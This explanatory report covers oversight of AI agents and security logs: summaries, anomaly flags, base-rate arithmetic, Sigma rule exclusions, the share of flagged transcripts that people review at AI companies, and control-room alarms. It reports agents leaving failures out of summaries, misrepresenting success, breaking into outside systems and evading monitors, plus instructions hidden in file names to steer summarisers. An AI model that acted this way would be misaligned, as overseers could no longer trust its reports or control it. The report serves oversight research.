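The software could group the records by machine instead. H would have about 20,000 records a day, so each batch of 100 would cover around seven minutes, and the first summaries could already mention the regular contacts. But grouping by machine or account would hide an attack like the password-guessing campaign that Microsoft described, which usually made one attempt per account per day. Any grouping makes some patterns easier to see and others harder.

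Another approach is to search first and summarise only the results. Cadet and colleagues built a system that runs a library of prewritten queries over the logs, groups and counts the matches, and gives a language model the results most relevant to a question. On 17 malware cases with 129 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 found on average 94% of what the reference answers contained, DeepSeek V3 found 89%, and four OpenAI models found between 64% and 69%. For one case with 3,694 log events, the researchers also gave six of the models as many raw logs as would fit. The models read only the earliest 22 to 158 events, which were mostly routine start-up activity. They identified the infected machine but missed all of the attackers' servers, and Claude's score fell from 100% to 50%. The queries avoid this problem, but the model can see only what the people who wrote them chose to search for.

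### Who writes the summary, and what supports it

The agent may write the summary itself, or a separate system may write it from the records. If the agent writes it, training on people's ratings can reward it for leaving out its failures, as in the CUDA example. A separate summariser doesn't have that incentive unless it is trained on the same ratings. But it may have to rely on records the agent wrote, and it also reads text that outsiders control. An attacker who can choose a file name, for example, can try to hide instructions to the summariser in it. Bilal and colleagues list such attacks among the threats to agents that run networks. Anthropic keeps the exact wording of its summariser's instructions secret as a precaution.

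*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for producing a separate account of an agent's work. Its example is a machine-learning research project in which a lead agent and its sub-agents generated about 13 million tokens. A language model labelled each of the lead agent's 580 outputs by its main activity, with a link back to the output. Only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. Because each output gets a single label, a secondary activity can go unrecorded, so Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

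Five runs of the labelling all agreed on about 82% of outputs, which shows that the labels were fairly consistent but not that they were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the labelling model and the model behind the agent, so the two may have had the same blind spots. Sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens, but their labels describe what the lead agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did.

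A summary can be free or traceable, whoever writes it. Each sentence in a traceable summary points to particular log lines and times, while a free summary has no such links. Traceability makes inventions and distortions much easier to find. A program can check that the cited lines exist and that a count or time matches them, although the overseer must still judge whether those lines support the sentence. The links may also lead to another derived view instead of raw records. In the system by Cadet and colleagues, they lead mostly to query results, such as counts.

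Links don't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. It helps if the summary also lists the systems and hours it covers and the records that nobody examined. Fixed headings can also help. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents a checklist for security reports, based on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. It includes supporting evidence, methods of analysis, the root cause and explicit assumptions. An empty heading makes a gap visible, but only for items that someone thought to put on the list.

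Anthropic's monitoring similarly links each report on a user to representative interactions. In an early evaluation by Sumers and colleagues, staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The researchers found the quality of the combined reports harder to measure. When a reviewer agreed that a report pointed to misuse, she read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions. This protects well against false accusations, but Sumers and colleagues describe no similar check for reports that look harmless, where an omission would do the most damage.

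*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) independently tested hierarchical summaries and found that they helped monitoring models recognise harmful computer use, especially the newer of two models. But monitors typically succeeded on only 65% to 85% of computer tasks, which the paper describes as too unreliable for the only safeguard.

### What the overseer would learn about machine H

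Suppose a separate system writes a traceable summary of the decision to cut H off from the network:

> From 02:00 to 08:00, H contacted one outside address 360 times, once a minute (connection records, 02:00 to 07:59). No other machine contacted that address that day (connection records, 00:00 to 24:00). Malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals. The agent cut H off at 08:01 (action log, 08:01).

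All the statements are correct, so checking them would only make the overseer more confident in the agent. The missing sentence might be "At 01:58, an administrator installed a program on H that checks for updates every minute (software records, 01:58)."

If the summariser had the software records, it may have dropped this entry in an early round as one of perhaps 2,000 routine installations that day. If it had only the connection records, even a perfect summary of them would omit the installation. In that case, a note that nobody had examined the software records would help, because the overseer could then look up one record instead of searching 100 million.

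### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Most of the evidence above comes from models that are now well behind the best, so it probably overstates how often a current model would make these mistakes. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 security incidents with 229 questions. Recent models did significantly better than earlier ones, especially on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. A decisive detail is also more likely to survive repeated summarising by a better model. If each round keeps the detail with probability 0.99, the detail survives four rounds with probability 0.96. A model that can summarise 10,000 items at once needs only two rounds.

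But even a model that reads logs perfectly has to decide what to keep, and the right choice depends on the question. In the simulated attack that Cadet and colleagues studied, the best models missed only one step, because a query for authentication records had a gap. A stronger model with the same query results would have missed it too. *LogSieve* (2026) removes about 40% of the text from logs of automated software builds while keeping what a model needs to explain why a build failed. Someone investigating an intruder in the build system might need some of the lines it removes. *KRONE* writes each summary once and stores it for reuse, which saves computation but fixes the summary's contents before anyone asks a new question.

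A question can also give the model a large hint. Jajodia and colleagues rewrote their test questions partly for this reason. One original question asked which address had carried out a port scan, a search for services that an intruder might attack. This revealed that a scan had taken place, so they asked instead whether there was any evidence of one. Even the new question directs the model to look for scanning, whereas a summariser working through a day's records before anyone suspects an attack has no such hint.

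Developers can tell a summariser to look beyond a fixed list of harms. Anthropic did this, and its system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list did not explicitly cover. But such a purchase looks dangerous without further context, unlike the installation of an update program. If a strong model could search the software records and had been told that the agent had cut off H, it would probably look for a recent installation, as a good analyst would.

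It is much harder to anticipate a question that nobody yet has a reason to ask. Suppose the maker of the update program discovers two weeks later that intruders had tampered with it. The overseer needs to know which of the 5,000 machines installed it, but the summary for that day mentions only 2,000 routine installations. That was a reasonable description when the model wrote it. She can find the affected machines only if the company kept the original records.

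## Anomaly flags and the arithmetic of rare events

A summary that fits a whole day onto a page may leave out the one record that matters. With anomaly flags, software tests every record and shows the overseer only the suspicious or unusual ones. Security teams call these flags alerts, and plant operators, who have similar trouble with them, call them alarms. Because every record gets the same test, a rare one isn't left out just for being rare. But the overseer has to decide which flags deserve her time, and when what she is looking for is rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false flags.

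### Fixed rules and learned models

Some flags come from fixed rules, where a person writes down a pattern and software flags every record that matches it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) studies rules written in Sigma, a public format that many security products can use. One rule flags any use of a standard Windows tool to encode a file, because intruders may do this when they steal data. Its author noted in the rule file that legitimate use would trigger it too. An ordinary Sigma rule checks one record at a time, so it couldn't detect machine H's regular contacts, each of which is unremarkable alone.

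Other flags come from a model that learns what is typical from past data and flags departures from it. It might learn that H usually contacts a few dozen familiar addresses during office hours, and then flag contact with a new address every minute through the night. Nobody has to describe the attack in advance, so a learned model can catch methods that no rule covers. But if malware was already running on H when the data was collected, the model will have learned regular contact with the malware's controller as part of the normal pattern.

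Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour don't always coincide. A newly installed update program changes H's traffic but does no damage. An intruder who signs in with a stolen password, during working hours and from the usual machine, may do a great deal of damage without departing from any pattern. A correct match with a rule shows only that the pattern is present. If H is checking for updates, the software has correctly identified the contacts as regular, so making it better at recognising regular contacts would not remove the flag.

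### What share of the flags are real

The share of flags that are real, called precision, depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all records that are of the kind sought. The detection rate, d, is the share of those records that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless records that it flags by mistake. Out of N records, the software correctly flags N × b × d and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

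precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of real flags to false ones is b/(1 − b) multiplied by d/f, where b is the share of records that are relevant, d is the share of relevant records the software flags, and f is the share of harmless records it flags. Since d can't exceed 1, this ratio can't rise much above b/f when b is small. If one record in a million is relevant and the software flags one harmless record in 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false flags for every real one, even if the software catches every relevant record.

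The base-rate fallacy is to judge a flag by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small network that produces a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records produces about 10 false flags a day, so about two-thirds of its flags are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false flags a day, and only about 2% of its flags are real.

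Suppose H does have malware, and its 360 contacts are the only relevant records among the day's 100 million. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the software flags all 360 along with about 1,000 harmless records. Its precision is 360/1,360, or about 26%. To reach 90% precision, it could make at most 40 false flags that day, a false-alarm rate of four in ten million.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers still often overlooked Axelsson's point. Most machine-learning detectors had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000. Researchers also tested them on data with far too many attacks, which made up 40% of the cases in one dataset. The table shows how much this matters, assuming the detectors catch every attack.

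| Data | Base rate | Precision at 1 false flag per 1,000 harmless records | Precision at 1 false flag per 100,000 harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research dataset | 40 in 100 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Axelsson's network | 20 in 1 million | 2% | 67% |
| Machine H's network | 360 in 100 million | 0.4% | 26% |

A buyer who saw only the result for the research dataset would expect almost every flag to be real. Other common measures can mislead in the same way. Accuracy is the share of all records that a detector classifies correctly, and a detector that never flags anything scores 99.9996% on H's network. Erbacher also found that papers calculated the "false alarm rate" in incompatible ways. Some divided false flags by harmless records, some divided false flags by all flags, and some gave the share of attacks that the detector missed. For the detector in the H example, these methods give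 0.001%, 74% and 0%.

Erbacher assumed that one analyst can handle 12 alerts an hour. At that speed, the 1,360 flags would take 113 hours, or about 14 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. In his own example, an organisation received 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day in 2011 and used a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets. The organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on duty at any time, so a false-alarm rate well below 1% can still make a detector useless. Few people would run a detector this way, and Erbacher notes that judging whole connections instead of packets reduces the problem.

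### Grouping flags and checking them twice

Grouping the flags by machine can reduce the work. If the 1,000 false flags were scattered at random over the other 4,999 machines, hardly any machine would have more than two or three, and H would stand out with 360.

False flags are rarely scattered like that, because a harmless program that triggers a flag will trigger it every time it runs. Three machines running update checks every minute for six hours would produce 1,080 false flags, about as many as the false-alarm rate predicts for the whole network. Grouping the flags by machine would then leave the overseer with four machines to investigate instead of 1,360 records, but H would look exactly like the other three.

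A second detector can also examine what the first one flagged. Its base rate is the first detector's precision, which is 26% here instead of 0.00036%. If the second detector catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly passes 1% of the others, 324 real flags and 10 false ones remain, a precision of 97%. SOCs increasingly use AI models for this second check.

As with extra sensors, this works only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If both read only connection records, both may well flag the update checks, leaving precision near 26%. A second detector that reads installation records could tell the four machines apart. A new source of evidence can therefore help more than a better model using the old one.

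### What security teams receive

Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day in one working security operations center. According to Dhananjeyan and U's account of the results, 0.01% of the alerts corresponded to true attacks, or about 2 to 13 alerts a day. Another 27% were attempted attacks that did not compromise anything, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation. At 12 alerts an hour per analyst, reading them all would take about 250 to 1,400 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

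The precision of these alerts depends on what the overseer wants to find. It is 0.01% if she wants only successful attacks, but about 27% if she also wants failed attempts. The 49% is perhaps the most useful figure, because it means almost half of the alerts were like an update check on H, where the rules worked as intended and the activity was harmless for reasons outside the record.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that this result comes from a single organisation, but they add that it is consistent with Axelsson's argument. Interviews suggest that other SOCs have a similar problem. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts described false-positive rates close to that figure. An estimate in an interview is much weaker evidence than a count, and some analysts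 may class correct matches on legitimate activity as false positives. Still, people who expect nearly every alert to be false will treat the next one as probably false. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the ways analysts cope include skimming alerts by severity, relying too heavily on the scores their tools assign, and suppressing whole groups of alerts.

### How exclusions accumulate

When a rule produces too many false flags, the people who maintain it can add an exclusion, an exception for some harmless activity. One Sigma rule flags the deletion or disabling of important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus software remove some of these tasks and add them again, so each upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022 a maintainer defined a filter that matches accounts belonging to a machine rather than a person. He then changed the rule's last line from

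condition: selection

to

condition: selection and not filter

The rule still looks for the same tasks, but no longer raises a flag when a machine account makes the change. If a rule already has a list of exceptions, a maintainer can also add to it without changing the condition. The rule's structure stays the same, so software that compares only the structure of two versions will miss the new exception.

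Dhananjeyan and U examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, the main public collection of Sigma rules. In 8,234 revisions of what the rules detect, they found 1,642 that added exclusions and 304 that removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Nearly a third of the additions were new entries in existing lists. Among the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer.

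An estimated 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. The study found no sign that maintainers review the riskiest ones sooner, such as those on a rule that is the collection's only cover for a particular method of attack. Of 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force at the end of the study, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules whose attack method was also covered by another rule. With only 71 cases in the smaller group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected a strong habit of reviewing these exclusions first.

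The counts are approximate. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and could judge 58 of the detected additions, of which 48 were correct. The method also misses some ways of narrowing a rule, such as replacing several exceptions with one broader one, so the true imbalance may be larger. SigmaHQ is a shared collection, and individual companies may manage their own rules better or worse, but many companies take rules from it and inherit the exclusions.

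Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because analysts reconsider a rule when it produces a flag that seems wrong, and an exclusion prevents those flags. The timing fits this explanation, since 76% of the withdrawals came within a year, while someone might still remember the reason for the exclusion. In one case, a maintainer excluded whole folders of programs and left a note asking users to list the specific programs they ran instead. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

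An exclusion does the most harm when an intruder can deliberately match it. A program without special privileges could match about 64% of the file names and locations in the exclusions, while 33% required privileged access. The study didn't look at attacks, so it can't show that anyone has used these gaps, although the researchers cite earlier work that evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a company's live network. They suggest giving exclusions an expiry date and first reviewing the 12% of file names and locations that are both broad and easy to match.

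Suppose H was only checking for updates, and an analyst excludes the update program's address so that other machines don't set off the same flag. That is sensible at the time, but if intruders had tampered with the program, the exclusion would also suppress flags for the traffic from every machine that installed it.

### How many flags people read at AI companies

AI companies run similar detectors, usually called monitors, on their own agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' disclosures, including figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. On the company's most-used internal platform, the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand,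 which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. People therefore read roughly one transcript in every one or two million. At OpenAI, people reviewed between 0.001% and 0.01% of the internal coding agents' transcripts.

Reviewing only 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts isn't necessarily a mistake, because if nearly all the flags are false, reading more would mostly waste time. But the results then depend heavily on how the company picks the 50. If 100 of the flagged transcripts are serious and people read 50 at random, they have only about a 5% chance of reading even one of the serious ones. Anthropic instead uses software to filter and summarise the flags first, which should do much better. It is unclear how much better because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

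GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes a related criticism. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial transcripts of harmful behaviour, but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a person. If monitors cover half of the agents' work and flag 90% of the serious cases there, the filters pass half of those to reviewers, and reviewers recognise 90% of the ones they see, then people would catch about 20% of all serious cases. The company could still truthfully report that its monitors flag 90% of the serious cases in the work they cover.

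Monitors sampled anywhere from all of the traffic from common agent software to 0.02% of some other traffic, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own account. It adds that the cybersecurity incidents behind a higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Even a perfect monitor would have examined only one in 500 transcripts there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, says the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

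Base rates for agents also differ widely by behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, which is common compared with network intrusions. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a detector in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse just after responding. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a detector with those rates looked for behaviour that occurs in 2% of cases, about 61% of its flags would be correct. For behaviour that occurs in one case in 10,000, less than 1% would be. The 78% may also overstate how much misuse the detector catches, since it excludes misuse that the stronger classifier misses.

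Even a prompt review may not stop an agent in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, reviewing them at 50 a week would take nearly two years, though a company could presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

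### When there is no flag

The overseer sees no flag on most of an agent's actions. How much this should reassure her depends mainly on the false-negative rate, the share of real problems that the detector misses. When real problems are rare and false flags are uncommon, the chance that an unflagged action is a real problem is about the base rate multiplied by the false-negative rate.

Suppose one machine in 5,000 has malware and a detector catches 80% of infected machines. A machine with no flag then has about one chance in 25,000 of being infected. The missing flag makes infection five times less likely, which is useful, but the machine was already 99.98% likely to be clean. If the detector runs on only a random 5% of machines and the overseer doesn't know which, an unflagged machine's chance of infection is about one in 5,200. If someone has switched the detector off, the chance is still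 one in 5,000, and the overseer sees the same screen in all three cases.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled the filters for almost a year. The setting affected people whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on the models. It also stopped the software from recording what the filters would have flagged, so there were no flags to review. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and, according to ai.rud.is, found no evidence of concerning misuse. That search is much better evidence against misuse than the eleven months without flags.

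Sometimes a detector works but nobody runs it on the right data. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for similar behaviour and found three incidents. According to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic then found that the search had left out some transcripts, which contained an earlier incident from January 2026. In a broader search of 481 million transcripts, software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that the 481 million transcripts contained no other incidents of this kind, provided the software recognised the signs of internet access.

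The false-negative rate can also be far higher for some kinds of cases than for others. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught two but missed the most serious, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. An average over many test cases would hide these differences between kinds of cases, and an intruder who studies a company's published rules can look for the cases those rules miss.

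Pistillo and colleagues propose estimating how many flaws go undetected by planting known ones among the agents' work and counting those that get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens its staff watch. For machine H's network, a harmless daily test record that should always raise a flag would show within a day whether the detector or its log had stopped working. Estimating the false-negative rate takes many more planted cases, and the estimate holds only for attacks that resemble them.

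## Alarms and AI advice in industrial control rooms

Operators of refineries, chemical plants and power stations have worked with anomaly flags for decades. If an operator doubts a reading on her screen, she can compare it with others, check a camera or ask a colleague on site to look, but each of these takes time. Operators' long experience has produced practical guidance on how many flags one person can handle, and some evidence on whether AI advice helps when there are too many.

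### How plant alarms work

A plant alarm goes off when a measurement reaches a limit engineers chose in advance. It indicates a problem that needs the operator's prompt attention, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016). In a plant, unlike in a security operations center, an "alert" is a milder notice, for example that a vessel has reached its working temperature.

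An alarm gives the operator a chance to fix a problem before automatic protection takes over. If she doesn't fix it, a "trip" may shut down the equipment, and restarting it can take a long time. Some alarms have no trip behind them, so the operator is the last line of defence.

Choosing an alarm limit means trading warning time against false alarms. Suppose a tank is safe down to a pressure of 90 kilopascals, and a fault lowers the pressure by one kilopascal a minute. An alarm at 98 gives the operator eight minutes to act, while an alarm at 92 gives her two. But if the pressure often dips to 98 in normal operation, the alarm at 98 will often be false.

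Engineers also give each alarm a priority so that the operator knows which to deal with first. These labels would be of little use if half the alarms had high priority. The Energy Institute takes its targets from EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide. About 5% of alarms should have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, with around 20 critical alarms in total.

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can respond, which EEMUA 191 defines as more than ten in ten minutes. The international standard IEC 62682 and the American standard ISA-18.2 also cover alarm management. These are the main alarm rates in EEMUA 191, as the Energy Institute summarises them:

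| Situation | Alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| Steady operation | One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Steady operation | Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Ten minutes during an upset | More than 100 | Excessive, and the operator will probably abandon the alarm system |
| Ten minutes during an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
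| Ten minutes during an upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied received at least 24,000 alerts a day, so it would need about 167 people on duty at all times to keep each person to the plant rate. The plant figures are only guides to workload, and an operator who receives six alarms an hour may still misunderstand one.

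Alarm rationalisation is a review of a plant's alarms to decide which to keep, change or remove. A site might list its ten most frequent alarms every three months and try to remove them or make them more useful. This reduces the load on operators, but the most important alarms are usually among the rarest and may never appear on the list. The Energy Institute therefore recommends that a team also review the high-priority alarms one by one, and ask whether each has a clear response and gives the operator enough time to carry it out.

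Removing an alarm can also do harm, even if it only repeats information from another screen, because experienced operators may have learned to treat it as the first sign of a particular fault. The guidance describes three parts of situation awareness: gathering information, interpreting it and anticipating what will happen next. Alarms mainly help operators gather information, although a good system can also help them interpret it by showing which alarm came first.

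### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted a refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the investigation by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. That morning staff shut down all the cracking company's units except one, which they tried to keep running when they should have stopped it. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into pipes leading to the flare, where a refinery burns off waste gas. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

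HSE found that the large number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling*. Even if they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, above the level EEMUA 191 calls excessive.

A screen that showed the flows into and out of the vessel together could have revealed that the valve reading was false, because liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. HSE found that the control room's graphics did not give the operators the overview they needed. Fewer alarms or better alarm priorities would not have corrected the reading.

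A plant can have too many alarms and still lack one that it needs. The lessons listed by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) include limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and also fitting critical high-level alarms to drums like the one in the flare system, so that liquid removal starts before they overflow.

### No alarms before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m., and nobody in the control room realised for more than an hour. During that time, three major power lines shut down after touching trees, which put more load on the remaining lines.

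The rest of the control system was still collecting mostly valid measurements from the power network. The operators could have found the problems by searching their screens, but they relied on alarms to know where to look. When a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operators had no alarm for it. Their own company's computer support staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

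The blackout had other causes, including overgrown trees and poor monitoring of the wider network, so working alarms might not have prevented it. But the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the network was healthy. A regular test alarm, like the daily test record for machine H's network, could have shown them that the software had failed. A test alarm would not have helped at Milford Haven, where the alarms were working but there were far too many of them.

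### An AI adviser for a simulated plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested three ways to help operators when a plant goes wrong. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The participants had an hour of training and then worked through three faults. There were four groups of 23:

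- The first group had alarms in no order of priority and procedures on paper.
- The second group had prioritised alarms and procedures on paper.
- The third group had prioritised alarms and procedures on a screen.
- The fourth group had everything the third had, plus an AI adviser.

In the first scenario, a tank's automatic pressure control failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and she had to switch to a backup that started slowly. The third was the hardest and included an alarm flood. A fault in the cooling system threatened to overheat the reactor, and only a colleague on site could repair the fault. The operator had to keep the reactor's temperature under control for 18 minutes.

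The adviser wasn't a language model. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe how it worked. It combined a model of the probabilities of different faults and outcomes with software trained by reinforcement learning. To detect a fault, it checked whether the plant's readings made sense together, using the measure

conflict = log( P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) )

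where each e is a reading or setting. The top of the fraction is how probable the combination would be if the readings had nothing to do with each other, and the bottom is how probable it is according to the model. A positive result means that the readings fit together badly.

Suppose the nitrogen control is on automatic 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time, but both happen together only 1% of the time. The conflict is log(0.09/0.01), or about 2.2. The adviser then tests whether a fault would explain the combination. If the fault is present 2% of the time and all three occur together 0.9% of the time, the conflict becomes log(0.0018/0.009), or about −1.6. The readings are now consistent, so the adviser reports the fault.

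It then predicted the plant's condition for each of the next ten minutes and looked for the actions with the best expected result, including the cost of accidents such as a tank explosion. In the first scenario, it recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, which the trained software narrowed to 5.6. If the software had suggested a number outside the range, the adviser would have discarded it and shown the operator the whole range.

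The adviser's first diagnosis could be wrong. In the second scenario, it diagnosed a fault in the automatic control when the readings so far fit both that fault and a failed supply. Ten seconds later the flow was still low, so the adviser changed its diagnosis and recommended the backup supply.

In the third scenario, the adviser used a smaller model built for that fault alone, because Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged that modelling the whole process was not feasible for their project. The model could warn about the reactor's temperature and suggest a cooling-water setting, but it did not represent everything that was causing alarms.

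### What helped, and when

Amazu and colleagues analysed results from 87 participants and compared each group with the one before it. Prioritising alarms made little difference in the first two scenarios, which had few alarms to sort. In the alarm flood, the group with prioritised alarms kept the reactor stable for longer and made fewer errors (p = 0.034). The p-value is the probability of a difference in errors at least this large if prioritisation had no effect.

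With the procedures on a screen instead of paper, people responded faster in the first scenario but acknowledged fewer alarms in the third. The error rate did not change significantly in any scenario.

People with the AI adviser reacted and recovered faster in the first two scenarios and had fewer alarms. Mietkiewicz and colleagues appear to report on the same two groups, one with on-screen procedures alone and one with the adviser as well. With the adviser, the average time to switch from automatic to manual control fell from 276 to 107 seconds in the first scenario and from 267 to 63 seconds in the second. But the adviser gave people an early warning as well as instructions, and an extra alarm at the same moment might have produced much of this large improvement. No group was given such an alarm for comparison.

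In the third scenario, the adviser made no significant difference to the error rate (p = 0.176). The only significant change was that people acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues use "response time" in this scenario for how long the operator kept the reactor stable, so a longer time is better, unlike in the other scenarios. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give an average of 788 seconds without the adviser and 680 seconds with it. The difference is not quite significant, but it suggests that the adviser may have made things worse.

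Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. The first two columns of results come from a Bayesian network, and the last two compare the models on the alarm flood.

| Support | First scenario | Second scenario | Alarm flood, Bayesian network | Alarm flood, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprioritised alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 69% | 22% | 31% |
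| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 99% | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI adviser | 98% | 91% | 31% | 45% |

In the flood, the Bayesian network ranks the group with the AI adviser third out of four, but the logistic regression ranks it first. The logistic regression appears to treat the groups as the numbers 1 to 4 and fit a single trend across them. If so, it assumes that each addition helps about as much as the last, and it would be unlikely to show that one of them did harm. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence that the adviser helped.

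The Bayesian network's 52% for prioritised alarms with paper procedures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Amazu and colleagues suggest that paper may have advantages in very complex situations because it is simple and familiar, but the difference in errors between the paper and on-screen groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555).

### How far to trust the results

The groups were small. In the flood, the Bayesian network's estimates correspond to about 5 successes among the 22 people in the first group and 12 among the 23 in the second. If three of those 12 had failed, the difference would be much less convincing.

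The paper's tables also contain 96 statistical tests. If none of the changes had any effect, about five would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05. In fact 25 did, so chance is a poor explanation for the results as a whole. But any single result near the threshold is uncertain, and the paper mentions no correction for the number of tests. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0005. The faster reactions with the adviser meet that standard, since their p-values round to zero, but the benefit of prioritisation in the flood does not.

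Few of the participants had worked as control room operators. Experienced operators already have a sense of which alarms matter, so prioritisation might help them less than it helped students. They might also spot bad advice more easily. The students had only an hour of training, which gave them little time to learn when they could trust the adviser.

Some participants made little use of the AI adviser. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several people did not immediately notice the adviser's suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. Others tried to follow both, thought they conflicted and gave up on the adviser. The results therefore show the effect of having the adviser available, which may differ from the effect of following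 its advice.

The same observations show how hard it is to ignore alarms. In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. Amazu and colleagues think the number of alarms overwhelmed them. If so, a correct recommendation on the screen may not be enough during a flood of alarms, and the system may also need to hide or delay the less important ones.

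### Faster decisions and weaker understanding

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. During each scenario, they asked participants what was happening and what they expected next (SPAM). After each scenario, participants rated their own understanding on a questionnaire (SART). The group with the adviser had lower SPAM scores, but SART scores did not differ significantly between groups. Those participants may have understood less without noticing, which would be worrying in an overseer. The two methods may also measure different things.

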